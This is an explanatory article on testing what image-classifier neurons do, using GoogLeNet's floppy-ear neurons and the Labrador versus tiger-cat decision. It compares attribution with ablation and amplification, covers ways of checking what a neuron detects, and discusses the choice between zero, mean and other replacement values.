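# Ablating and amplifying neurons in image classifiers to test what moves a decision between dog and cat classes

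## The floppy-ear example and how an image classifier reaches a decision

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". It computes these scores using thousands of internal units, or neurons, some of which respond to things a person would recognise, such as a wheel, a patch of fur or a drooping ear. To test whether one of these neurons affects the classifier's answer, researchers can change its output while the network runs. They either ablate the neuron, replacing its output so that it no longer carries its normal signal, or amplify it, raising its output. Then they measure how much the dog and cat scores change.

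The floppy-ear example comes from Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interactive article in the online journal Distill. They ran a photograph of a puppy and a kitten through Google's GoogLeNet classifier, also called InceptionV1. At mixed4d, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, they estimated how much each neuron counted towards "Labrador retriever" and how much towards "tiger cat". Floppy-ear detectors counted more towards "Labrador retriever". GoogLeNet has several of these detectors, which respond to slightly different ear lengths, droops and surroundings.

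The article did not test whether the floppy-ear neurons cause the Labrador classification, although the example is easy to read as proof that they do. Understanding why requires knowing roughly how the network gets from pixels to a class.

### From pixels to class scores

GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer works on the output of the one below. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across its input. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. One such set of weights, applied everywhere in the picture, produces one channel: a map of where a pattern occurs and how strongly. The activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ is

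$$a_k(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{m,i,j} w_{k,m}(i,j)\; h_m(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $h_m$ is channel $m$ of the layer below, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b_k$. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0,u)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so no activation in such a layer is negative.

Olah and colleagues picture a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. They use "neuron" only for a single cell of that cube. The word also commonly means a whole channel across all positions, which is what it means from here on.

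*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network for that year's ImageNet object-recognition challenge. Its building block is the Inception module, which runs convolutions of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) alongside a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each small window, then stacks all the results as channels for the next layer (*Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning*, 2016, appendix on GoogLeNet). GoogLeNet has nine of these modules in a row. The early ones respond mostly to edges, and the later ones to more complex shapes and parts of objects. Mixed4d is the sixth, so three more modules of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling lie between a floppy-ear neuron there and the final scores.

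During training, GoogLeNet's designers also attached an extra classifier to the sixth module, mixed4d, and another to the third, to make the lower layers better at telling classes apart. It is unclear whether this is related to how readable mixed4d's channels are. Olah and colleagues said they did not know why GoogLeNet's neurons were unusually meaningful.

After the last module the network averages each channel over all positions. For each class it then takes a weighted sum of those averages and adds a constant. The result is the logit of the class, written $z_c$ for class $c$: a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

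$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

Because all classes share the same denominator, it cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{Labrador}}}{p_{\text{tiger cat}}} = z_{\text{Labrador}} - z_{\text{tiger cat}}$$

Which of the two classes is ahead, and by how much, depends only on the gap between their logits. A neuron that adds 2 to both logits doesn't change the ratio of the two probabilities. If it adds 2 to the Labrador logit alone, the ratio of Labrador's probability to tiger cat's is multiplied by about 7.4 ($e^2 \approx 7.4$).

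### ImageNet's dogs and cats

The classifier can only output a class from its training list, which is lopsided. The list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest built on ImageNet, which began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. The most used version of the dataset has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, which also lists all the classes.

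Numbers 151 to 268 on that list, which starts at zero, are domestic dogs. These 118 classes run from "Chihuahua" to "Mexican hairless", and nearly all of them are breeds. Numbers 281 to 285 are domestic cats: "tabby", "tiger cat", "Persian cat", "Siamese cat" and "Egyptian cat". Wolves, foxes and the dingo have their own classes, as do the lynx, the lion and other wild cats.

Persian and Siamese are breeds, but "tabby" and "tiger cat" are coat patterns. The two patterns overlap, since in ordinary English a tiger cat is a striped tabby, so a striped kitten could fairly go into either class. Some dog classes overlap too, such as "Eskimo dog, husky" and "Siberian husky", but most name separate breeds, such as "Labrador retriever" and "golden retriever". The large number of dog classes suited breed recognition. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a summary of one team's entry, reports that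 the 2012 challenge included a separate task on telling dog breeds apart.

The imbalance affects any experiment on "dog versus cat". If a network ignored the picture and gave every class the same logit, the dog classes together would still receive 11.8% of the probability and the domestic cat classes 0.5%. Comparing "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" avoids this by taking one class from each side, but it ignores the other 117 dog classes and four domestic cat classes.

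The list contains far more pairs of dog breeds than pairs of a dog and a cat, and training rewards a network for separating beagles from huskies just as it does for separating beagles from tabbies. Ear shape helps with both. A floppy-ear neuron could therefore matter a lot for choosing among breeds but fairly little for choosing between a dog and a cat.

### What the article calculated

Olah and colleagues used a method of attribution, which estimates how much a neuron contributed to an output without changing the neuron. Theirs was a simple one. They multiplied each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. For a whole channel, one adds up the products over all positions:

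$$A_{k\to c} = \sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_k(x,y)}$$

Suppose a floppy-ear neuron is active at a single position with the value 4, and the Labrador logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of extra activation there. The attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation were set to zero. The estimate is exact if the slope of 0.5 at the current activation stays the same down to zero.

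The group published code for the same photograph and layer in a notebook for Lucid, its software library for visualising networks. The code runs the image through GoogLeNet, records the activations at mixed4d, and computes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to them. It uses non-negative matrix factorization to sort the layer's activity into six groups of channels, with the channels in each group tending to fire together in the same parts of this picture. It then calculates attributions for these groups rather than for single channels. The notebook orders the groups from left to right by where each one peaks in the photograph, and prints their attributions to the two classes. The last column below is the difference between the two attributions, calculated from the unrounded figures.

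| Group, left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Labrador minus tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

The two leftmost groups strongly favour Labrador and the two rightmost favour tiger cat, as expected for a picture with a dog on one side and a cat on the other. Group 4 contributes almost nothing to the choice between the classes, because its attribution to "tiger cat" is almost as large as its positive attribution to "Labrador retriever". Someone who looked only at the Labrador attribution would mistake it for evidence for a Labrador. Group 3 counts against both classes but favours Labrador overall, because it counts against tiger cat more.

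Each of these numbers is the attribution of a group of channels for one photograph, not of a single floppy-ear neuron. The article's figure comparing the two classes does use single channels of mixed4d. It shows a synthetic image of what each channel responds to, beside the channel's estimated support for each class, and readers can open a heatmap of where in the photograph the channel fired.

In a Google blog post announcing the article, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that the network detects a floppy ear and that this "increases the probability" of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". This causal claim about probabilities goes further than the published code, which computes an estimate of the effect on logits. If a floppy ear raised the Labrador logit by 1 and the beagle logit by 3, the Labrador probability could fall, because the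 probabilities of all classes sum to 1.

In the article itself, the group was more careful, writing that none of the many attribution methods seemed clearly right and that there was reason to think none of the existing ones was quite right. It worried most that an output can depend on several inputs jointly, in which case no division of the credit is obviously correct.

It can be hard to divide credit for an output between neurons. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ear} + \text{snout} - 1)$, and the ear and snout neurons below it both output 1, so the later neuron also outputs 1. If both inputs start at zero and the ear is turned on first, the output stays at 0 until the snout is turned on, so the snout seems to deserve all the credit. In the reverse order, the ear gets all the credit. Researchers call this path-dependence. Activation times gradient gives each input a credit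 of 1, which adds up to 2 for an output of 1.

Olah and colleagues believed that the problem did not dominate their results. They argued that attribution between neighbouring layers is reliable because the mapping is close to linear. For layers further apart, they relied only on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from the output back to pixels. Mixed4d has three modules above it, so attribution from it to the output is less certain. They report no measurements of how well such estimates agree with measured effects. Similar doubts persist. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) say that attributions to input features commonly highlight important and irrelevant features alike.

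### Observing, estimating and intervening

A researcher can study a floppy-ear neuron in three ways, and only the last of them changes anything in the network.

Observing means recording when the neuron fires. Another of the group's Lucid notebooks does this for the dog-and-cat photograph by listing the four most active channels at each position of mixed4d, next to a picture of what each channel responds to. The list shows that a floppy-ear neuron is active on the puppy's head, but not what the rest of the network does with the signal.

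Estimating means using the activations and gradients of an unaltered run to calculate how much the neuron probably contributed. The floppy-ear example uses this method. Its code computes the activations of mixed4d, feeds them back into the network unchanged, and calculates the gradient.

To intervene, the researcher changes the activations, for example by setting the floppy-ear channel to zero or doubling it, then runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the new logits with the old ones. Going from estimating to intervening takes little extra code, because the estimation code already extracts the activations and feeds them back into the network. Unlike the estimate, the result is a measured change in the output, and it includes all the nonlinear effects of the ReLUs and pooling steps after mixed4d.

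This is necessary because a neuron can fire on nearly every Labrador without the decision depending on it. Labradors have floppy ears, so a neuron that responds to floppy ears will fire on photographs of them whatever the later layers do with its signal. Those layers may give the signal almost no weight. They may pass it equally to "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", much as the estimates suggest for group 4, or use it mainly to tell a Labrador from a husky. Other neurons that respond to the snout, fur or floppy ears may also carry enough information to keep the Labrador logit well ahead without this one. The neuron's recorded activity would look the same in all of these cases.

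An estimate does better, since the gradient reflects how the later layers treat the signal. But the gradient describes only small changes around the present activation, and silencing a neuron that fires strongly is a large change. Suppose the later neuron from the ear-and-snout case received an ear signal of 3 instead of 1, with the snout still at 1. It would output 3, and activation times gradient would attribute 3 to the ear. Now suppose a second floppy-ear neuron is also at 3, and a pooling step passes on only the larger of the two ear signals. Silencing either ear neuron alone would change nothing, because the other would still supply 3. Activation times gradient could still assign the full 3 to one of them, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

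## Choosing a neuron and checking what it detects

Mixed4d has 528 channels, and a researcher can use attribution to shortlist which ones to ablate, although it doesn't settle what a neuron does. The researcher runs a set of dog and cat photographs through GoogLeNet, calculates each channel's attribution to "Labrador retriever" and to "tiger cat", subtracts the second from the first and ranks the channels by the average difference. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* filters mixed4d's channels in much the same way, but for one photograph. Averaging over many gives a more general list. If a channel favours the dog in some pictures and the cat in others, its differences can average to zero, so it helps to look at their spread as well.

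Testing a channel that the estimate overrates wastes only one ablation, but an underrated channel may never be tested. The shortlist should therefore also include a few channels that fire strongly on dogs or cats despite low estimates.

The photographs used to choose and check a neuron should not be the ones used later to measure its effect. With 528 candidates, a channel can rank at the top partly by luck. If no channel had any real average effect and each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of the 528 estimates would still be about 0.3. That apparent effect would vanish on new photographs. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked the units of a scene classifier on the training images, then used separate validation images to measure the effect of removing them.

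ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, which makes 5,900 photographs of dogs but only 250 of domestic cats. Splitting the cat photographs in half leaves 125 for choosing the neuron and 125 for the test.

GoogLeNet has several slightly different floppy-ear neurons, so if the shortlist contains one, it may well contain others. Silencing one leaves the others active, so a small effect would show only that the network can do without that neuron. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether the claim concerns one channel or all the floppy-ear channels, and should record channels by layer and number, since "floppy ear" describes several.

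### What the strongest photographs leave out

The next step is to find out what each shortlisted neuron responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on how GoogLeNet's neurons connect to one another, gives seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves and suggests using the same kinds for other neurons. The easiest to gather comes from sorting a large set of photographs by how strongly they excite the neuron and looking at the top few.

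The few images that excite a neuron most can mislead us about what it detects. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, to zero in turn. For each validation image, they averaged the changes in accuracy and in loss (a measure of how wrong the predicted probabilities are), each as a fraction of the network's total. They then asked how much of a channel's total impact came from the images that excited it most.

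| Images that excite the channel most | Share of impact, average over all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 of 50,000 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 15 images have nearly nine times the impact of 15 average ones, but they account for only a quarter of one per cent of the total impact. The measure adds up absolute changes, so the total includes thousands of tiny shifts, both helpful and harmful. Even so, 15 images show very little of what the channel does.

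In one of their examples, neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A researcher who looked only at the photographs that activate it most could ruin a dog-cat experiment, because they would wrongly drop the neuron as irrelevant to dogs or use it as an irrelevant neuron for comparison.

The remedy is to look also at photographs that activate the neuron moderately. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides a neuron's activations into ten intervals and draws random images from each. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article to *Zoom In*, looks for a second function in its neurons by sorting images from different activation strengths according to what they contain, and concludes that any such function would have to be rare.

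Another weakness of photographs is that sampling more of them does not separate features that occur together. Dogs with floppy ears also have dog fur and snouts, so a neuron that responds to fur or snouts will have floppy-eared dogs among the images that activate it most. Photographs also don't make it obvious when a neuron responds to the absence of a feature, which is the subject of *What is Missing?* (2026). A neuron that fires on animal heads without pointed ears would have many spaniels among its top images, and could be mistaken for a neuron that detects floppy ears.

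### Images optimised to excite the neuron

Feature visualisation tries to separate the cause of a neuron's firing from whatever usually accompanies it. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. For a whole channel $k$, the aim is to find the image

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \Big[\sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y;I) - \lambda R(I)\Big]$$

where $R$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without some constraint the method produces noisy, high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier Distill article, describes several constraints. One is a penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

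The finished picture has an advantage over photographs because it contains only what raised the activation or what the constraint favoured. But the method usually returns one extreme image, and a neuron may respond to several kinds of thing. The article addresses this by making several images at once and rewarding them for differing from each other.

The single optimised image for channel 143 of mixed4a had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of optimised images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested fur texture instead. The photographs that excited the neuron broadly supported this second reading, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. If someone ablated this channel thinking it detected dog heads, a change in cat scores would look puzzling, but it would be unsurprising for a fur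 detector because cats have fur too. Varied images can also mislead, because optimising them to differ can add features, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (NeurIPS 2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether these pictures help people predict what a neuron in GoogLeNet will do. They took photographs that strongly excited a channel and made two versions of each, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and one with the patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw both versions and tried to pick the one that excited the channel more. For reference, some had nine images optimised to excite the channel, others had nine of the photographs that excited it most, and others had no images. Each condition had 50 crowdworkers.

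Guessing would give 50%. Participants without any reference images scored 60%, and those with either optimised images or photographs scored 67%. Mixing the two kinds or blurring all but the important part of the photographs made no real difference. Picking the version in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 73% with photographs and 69% with optimised images.

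The test was limited because its patches were all the same size and shape and its channels were a random sample, whereas an ablation study would pick a channel whose images look clear. A few channels were easy to predict, but a gain of seven points over having no pictures is a weak basis for saying that a neuron detects ears. Covering the ear in a photograph and recording the activation takes a few lines of code, and it measures the ear's effect on the neuron, which the pictures only let a researcher guess.

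### Drawn and rendered examples

Artificial images let a researcher change one property while keeping the rest constant. Olah and colleagues tested curve neurons on drawn curves that varied in orientation, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near the expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the group rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron, its activation gradually fell while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

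To test a neuron that seemed to detect dog heads from any angle, researchers used a 3D model to render heads in different poses. The same method would work for ears. A series of rendered heads with the same fur, snout and lighting, but with ears that droop a little further in each picture, would show what range of droop each of GoogLeNet's floppy-ear neurons responds to, and which would still fire if the researcher silenced one of them. Putting the same ears on a cat's head would test whether a neuron responds to them without the rest of the dog.

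Rendering takes effort, as the group acknowledged, and tests only the properties that someone thought to vary. A rendered head also differs from the photographs GoogLeNet was trained on, so the neuron may fail to activate because the fur looks like plastic.

### Overlap with labelled regions

None of the checks so far gives a score that a researcher could use to compare hundreds of neurons. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues developed, does. It sets a threshold $t_k$ for each channel $k$ so that the activation exceeds it at 1% of positions across all images. It then compares the region above the threshold with the region that shows a given concept $c$, using intersection over union:

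$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{P\big[s_c = 1 \ \text{and}\ a_k > t_k\big]}{P\big[s_c = 1 \ \text{or}\ a_k > t_k\big]}$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 wherever the concept appears and 0 elsewhere, and the probabilities are calculated over all positions in all images. A score of 1 means the two regions coincide exactly. In the 2020 work, another network marked the regions for 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The group labelled each unit with its best-matching concept and left matches below 4% out of its summary of detectors.

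The activation threshold limits how high IoU can be, so a cut-off of 4% is less lenient than it sounds. If floppy ears covered 0.2% of all positions in a set of photographs, a channel above its threshold at 1% of positions could not have an IoU over 20%, even if it covered all the ears. In the scene classifier, unit 150 scored only 9.0% for "airplane", yet a simple cut-off on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else.

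The label can be no more precise than the list of concepts. If the list has "ear" but no "floppy ear", a neuron for drooping ears and a neuron for pointed ears could both be labeled "ear", even though the dog-cat experiment depends on the difference between them. The method also excludes everything below the top 1% of activations, and a single best label omits whatever else the neuron responds to.

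### Reading the weights into and out of the neuron

All these checks look only at how the neuron responds to images. A researcher can also examine the network's weights to see which neurons feed into it and which neurons receive its output. A positive weight means that one neuron excites the next at that relative position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. A floppy-ear neuron should get its input from neurons that detect plausible parts of an ear, such as fur and suitably curved edges, and send its output to neurons for which an ear is useful evidence, such as those that detect dog heads.

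For curve neurons, this kind of reading passed a demanding test. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small artificial network built from scratch using an interpretation of GoogLeNet's weights. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations.

Weights can be hard to interpret. Many convolutions in GoogLeNet first reduce the number of channels and then apply a 3×3 or 5×5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights to get one connection between named neurons, but this leaves out the ReLU between them. They also found many small weights whose role they did not understand. The weights out of a mixed4d neuron connect it only to the first of the three modules above it.

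The weights can reveal structure that photographs might not, as the dog-head example shows. GoogLeNet handles left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways that run through three layers and inhibit each other at each step. The pathways then merge into neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces, although some signals about parts of the head reach those neurons by more direct routes.

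Silencing a left-facing neuron should mainly affect photographs of dogs that face left, so averaging over all dogs would dilute the effect. Inhibition of the right-facing pathway can also hide part of it. Suppose an early left-facing neuron outputs 5. In the next layer, it adds 5 to a left-facing neuron and subtracts 5 from a right-facing one. The right-facing neuron receives 3 from elsewhere, so it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-5)=0$. A merging neuron adds the two outputs and gets 5. Silencing the early neuron drops the left-facing neuron above it to 0 but raises the right-facing one to 3. The merged signal therefore falls by 2, whereas activation times gradient would have predicted 5. To learn how much the classifier depends on dog heads in general, it makes more sense to silence the merging neuron, or both pathways together.

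### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons, which Olah and colleagues call polysemantic, respond to several different things. Channel 55 of mixed4e, the module after mixed4d, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* had already found that a varied set of optimised images for this neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. According to Olah and colleagues, the optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron is not detecting a feature that cats and cars share.

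Neuron 4e:55 might well rank high on a dog-cat shortlist, and in a set of only dogs and cats, the images that activate it most would make it look like a plain cat detector. Silencing it would remove both a signal about faces and a signal about legs, so a fall in the cat scores could not be attributed to either one. Boosting it would send later layers a signal that they may partly use as evidence for a car. The "sports car" score could rise along with the "tiger cat" score, and a comparison between dogs and cats would not show this. It is therefore worth checking a neuron on photographs from all 1,000 classes and recording all 1,000 logits during the ablation.

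Neurons near the floppy-ear neurons need particularly careful checking. Mixed4c contains a fairly clean car detector, but in the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs (Olah and colleagues call this superposition). A "dog" neuron in mixed4d may therefore also carry some information about cars.

### Automated labels

Checking one neuron by hand can take days, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces the field from Network Dissection to systems in which a language model writes the description. Many of these methods describe only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which has the drawbacks discussed above. More recent tools also test edited images. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives instructions for a labelling agent that may recolour a picture, change its texture while keeping the silhouette,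 or crop it to one part, and then check whether the neuron still activates. Changing the texture would be a good way to test whether a supposed ear neuron responds to ear shape or to fur.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a neuron's label iteratively. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly activate the neuron and five picked at random. In each round, a language model uses the scores to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring entry becomes the label. About a quarter of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

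On a standard benchmark, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. AUC here is the chance that a generated picture of the labelled concept excites the neuron more than a control image does. The benchmark uses the same kind of image generator as LINE, so the group also compared the labels with activations on ordinary photographs. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A label can therefore pick out images that excite a neuron but be a poor guide to its activations over a whole dataset.

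The group then tested some labels by having an image-editing model remove the named object from a photograph and comparing the neuron's activation before and after. For neurons labelled "volcano" and "steam train", removing the object brought the activation close to zero. Other edits failed, sometimes leaving part of the object in place or changing an unrelated part of the scene. Some edited images also came back at a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. Someone therefore has to look at each edited image before trusting the measured activation.

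For floppy ears, the instruction would have to be narrow, because removing the whole dog would silence a snout neuron as well as an ear neuron and would seem to confirm either label. LINE also has trouble with neurons like 4e:55. In one run, the search first ranked "pool table" as the best concept, then "weightlifting", and after that tried only variations on weights and bars. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that it missed other things the neuron might respond to. For such neurons, the full scoreboard is more informative than the top label.

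### What excites a neuron and what it affects

Apart from reading the outgoing weights, every check in this procedure tests what makes the neuron fire, not how it affects the class scores. Two neurons could fire on exactly the same floppy ears while one excites dog-head neurons and the other inhibits cat-face neurons. Both would get the same label from photographs, optimised images and LINE, but silencing the first would tend to lower the dog logits, while silencing the second would tend to raise the cat logits.

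Measuring a classifier's output after editing an image does not show which neurons caused the change. *OCCAM* (2026) removes the region of an image that shows a concept and records how much the logit of the predicted class falls. If covering a dog's ears lowers the Labrador logit, the ears affect the classifier's output, but the effect may depend on any of its neurons.

The clearest evidence that a neuron's description can fail to predict its effects comes from language models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether intervening on neurons had the effects implied by GPT-4's descriptions of them. On most tasks, the described neurons did about as well as randomly chosen ones. The only exception was numerical expressions. Image classifiers may behave differently.

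## Silencing or boosting the neuron: what to put in its place

The layers after mixed4d need a number for every channel, so a researcher who silences a channel has to replace its value with another number. The choice of replacement can matter as much as the choice of neuron.

Write $a_k(x,y;I)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ on image $I$. An intervention replaces it with a new value $a'_k(x,y;I)$ and leaves the other channels alone. The effect on the logit of class $c$ is

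$$\Delta_c(I) = z_c(I;\ a_k \to a'_k) - z_c(I)$$

### The possible replacements

| Replacement | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the neuron never fires? |
| Mean ablation | $\bar a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n a_k(x,y;I_n)$ | Does it matter how this image's activation differs from the average? |
| Resampling | $a_k(x,y;I')$, with $I'$ picked at random | Does it matter that the activation came from this image? |
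| Patching | $a_k(x,y;J)$, with $J$ picked on purpose | How much of the difference between $I$ and $J$ acts through this neuron? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*_k$ that does least harm | How well can the network do without this neuron's information? |
| Multiplying | $s\,a_k(x,y;I)$ | What if the existing signal were weaker or stronger? |
| Adding | $a_k(x,y;I) + c$ | What if the signal rose by the same amount everywhere? |
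| Fixing high | $q_k$, a high percentile of the neuron's activations | What if the neuron fired strongly whatever the picture? |

The mean can be one number for the whole channel or a separate number for each position, and the two can give different results. Mixed4d outputs a 14 × 14 grid of 196 positions. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron outputs 4 at five positions and 0 at the other 191, for a total of 20, and its average over many images and positions is 0.1. Mean ablation with a single number puts 0.1 at every position, for a total of 19.6. This removes the ear signal from the dog's head, but a later step that sums the channel over the image would give almost the same result as before.

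Resampling copies a whole activation map from another photograph, so an ear signal may end up where the original photograph shows grass or a sofa. The result also depends on which photograph is chosen, so the researcher should repeat the test with many photographs and average the results.

The last three rows are forms of amplification. Multiplying by $s = 2$ doubles the signal, $s = 1$ changes nothing and $s = 0$ is zero ablation. Multiplication cannot create an ear signal in a cat photograph where the neuron's activation is zero. If the logit depended linearly on the neuron, doubling its activation would raise the logit by as much as zeroing would lower it, so comparing the two changes is a quick test for nonlinearity.

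Adding a constant creates a signal where there was none, but it does so at all 196 positions, including the background. Setting the neuron to a high percentile of its activations keeps each value within its normal range, but a map with high values everywhere corresponds to a picture tiled with ears. Raising the values at only a few positions is closer to what a real photograph produces. A neuron that fires at fewer than 1% of positions has a 99th percentile of zero, so for such a neuron it makes more sense to take the percentile of the nonzero activations.

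### When zero is an abnormal value

Some neurons are active on every image. A later neuron that receives such an activation $a$ through a weight $w$ adds $wa$ to its sum, which splits into two parts:

$$w\,a = w\,\bar a + w\,(a - \bar a)$$

The first part is the same for every image and works like the constant $b_k$ that training sets for each channel, while the second varies with the image. Mean ablation removes only the second part, and zero ablation removes both. If a neuron outputs between 9 and 11 on every photograph, the later layers never received a zero from it during training. Zeroing it could lower the Labrador logit even if the neuron responded identically to dogs and cats.

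Yavuz (2026) reports a clear case of this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a single-author preprint on language models. The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz measured the answer margin, the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other, which has the same form as Labrador minus tiger cat. Yavuz then selected 12 neurons with large effects, six by measurement and six by an activation-times-gradient estimate. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effect carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

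The model depended on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital, even though by the usual standards they seem to help pick the right one. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, or with the average over those questions, the margin stayed within about 1% of its original value. The activations typically differed from their average by 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53, so zeroing moved them about twenty times as far as changing the question did.

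A second experiment in the preprint, which used two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, gave a different result. It again selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. In the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions did as much damage as zeroing them. The median fall was 1.37 times the original margin with the replacement values and 1.31 times with zeros. Zero ablation alone could not have revealed this difference between the experiments. Both were small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and one random group of neurons per question for comparison.

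Larger models contain more extreme examples. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found two activations in LLaMA2-7B that averaged about 2,557 and −1,507 and varied by only about 5% between texts. Setting these to zero where they first appear cut average accuracy on five language tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm. In the vision transformer CLIP ViT-L, zeroing the two largest activations also lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, while setting them to their means barely changed it.

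### Zero and the mean in image classifiers

A floppy-ear neuron in GoogLeNet is probably the opposite of these cases. Its ReLU prevents negative values, and most positions in most photographs contain no floppy ear, so zero should be its most common output. The later layers have therefore often received zero from it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the mean in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based mainly on language models, because they see no special meaning in a zero activation. But zero does have a special meaning for a ReLU channel, because it is the output whenever the pattern is absent.

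Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared fixing a neuron at zero with fixing it at its mean. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for small photographs and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, all with ReLUs. Using the mean damaged performance more, so they used zero for the rest of their experiments. A likely reason is that a neuron that is usually silent but sometimes fires strongly rarely outputs its mean, so fixing it there would add a faint false signal to every picture.

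In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found no significant difference between constants in a vision transformer. They replaced half of the neurons in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, and tested the network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 80.32% to 48.65% with either zeros or means, and to 47.72% with each neuron's most common value. They repeated this with three random selections of neurons, and the selection made more difference than the constant. These neurons have no ReLU, and most have activations spread evenly around zero, so all three constants are nearly equal.

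Mean ablation can still greatly reduce a convolutional network's accuracy if the neurons matter. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, by importance. Removing the top ten filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, while removing 20 random ones made no difference. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists this work as an example of mean ablation.

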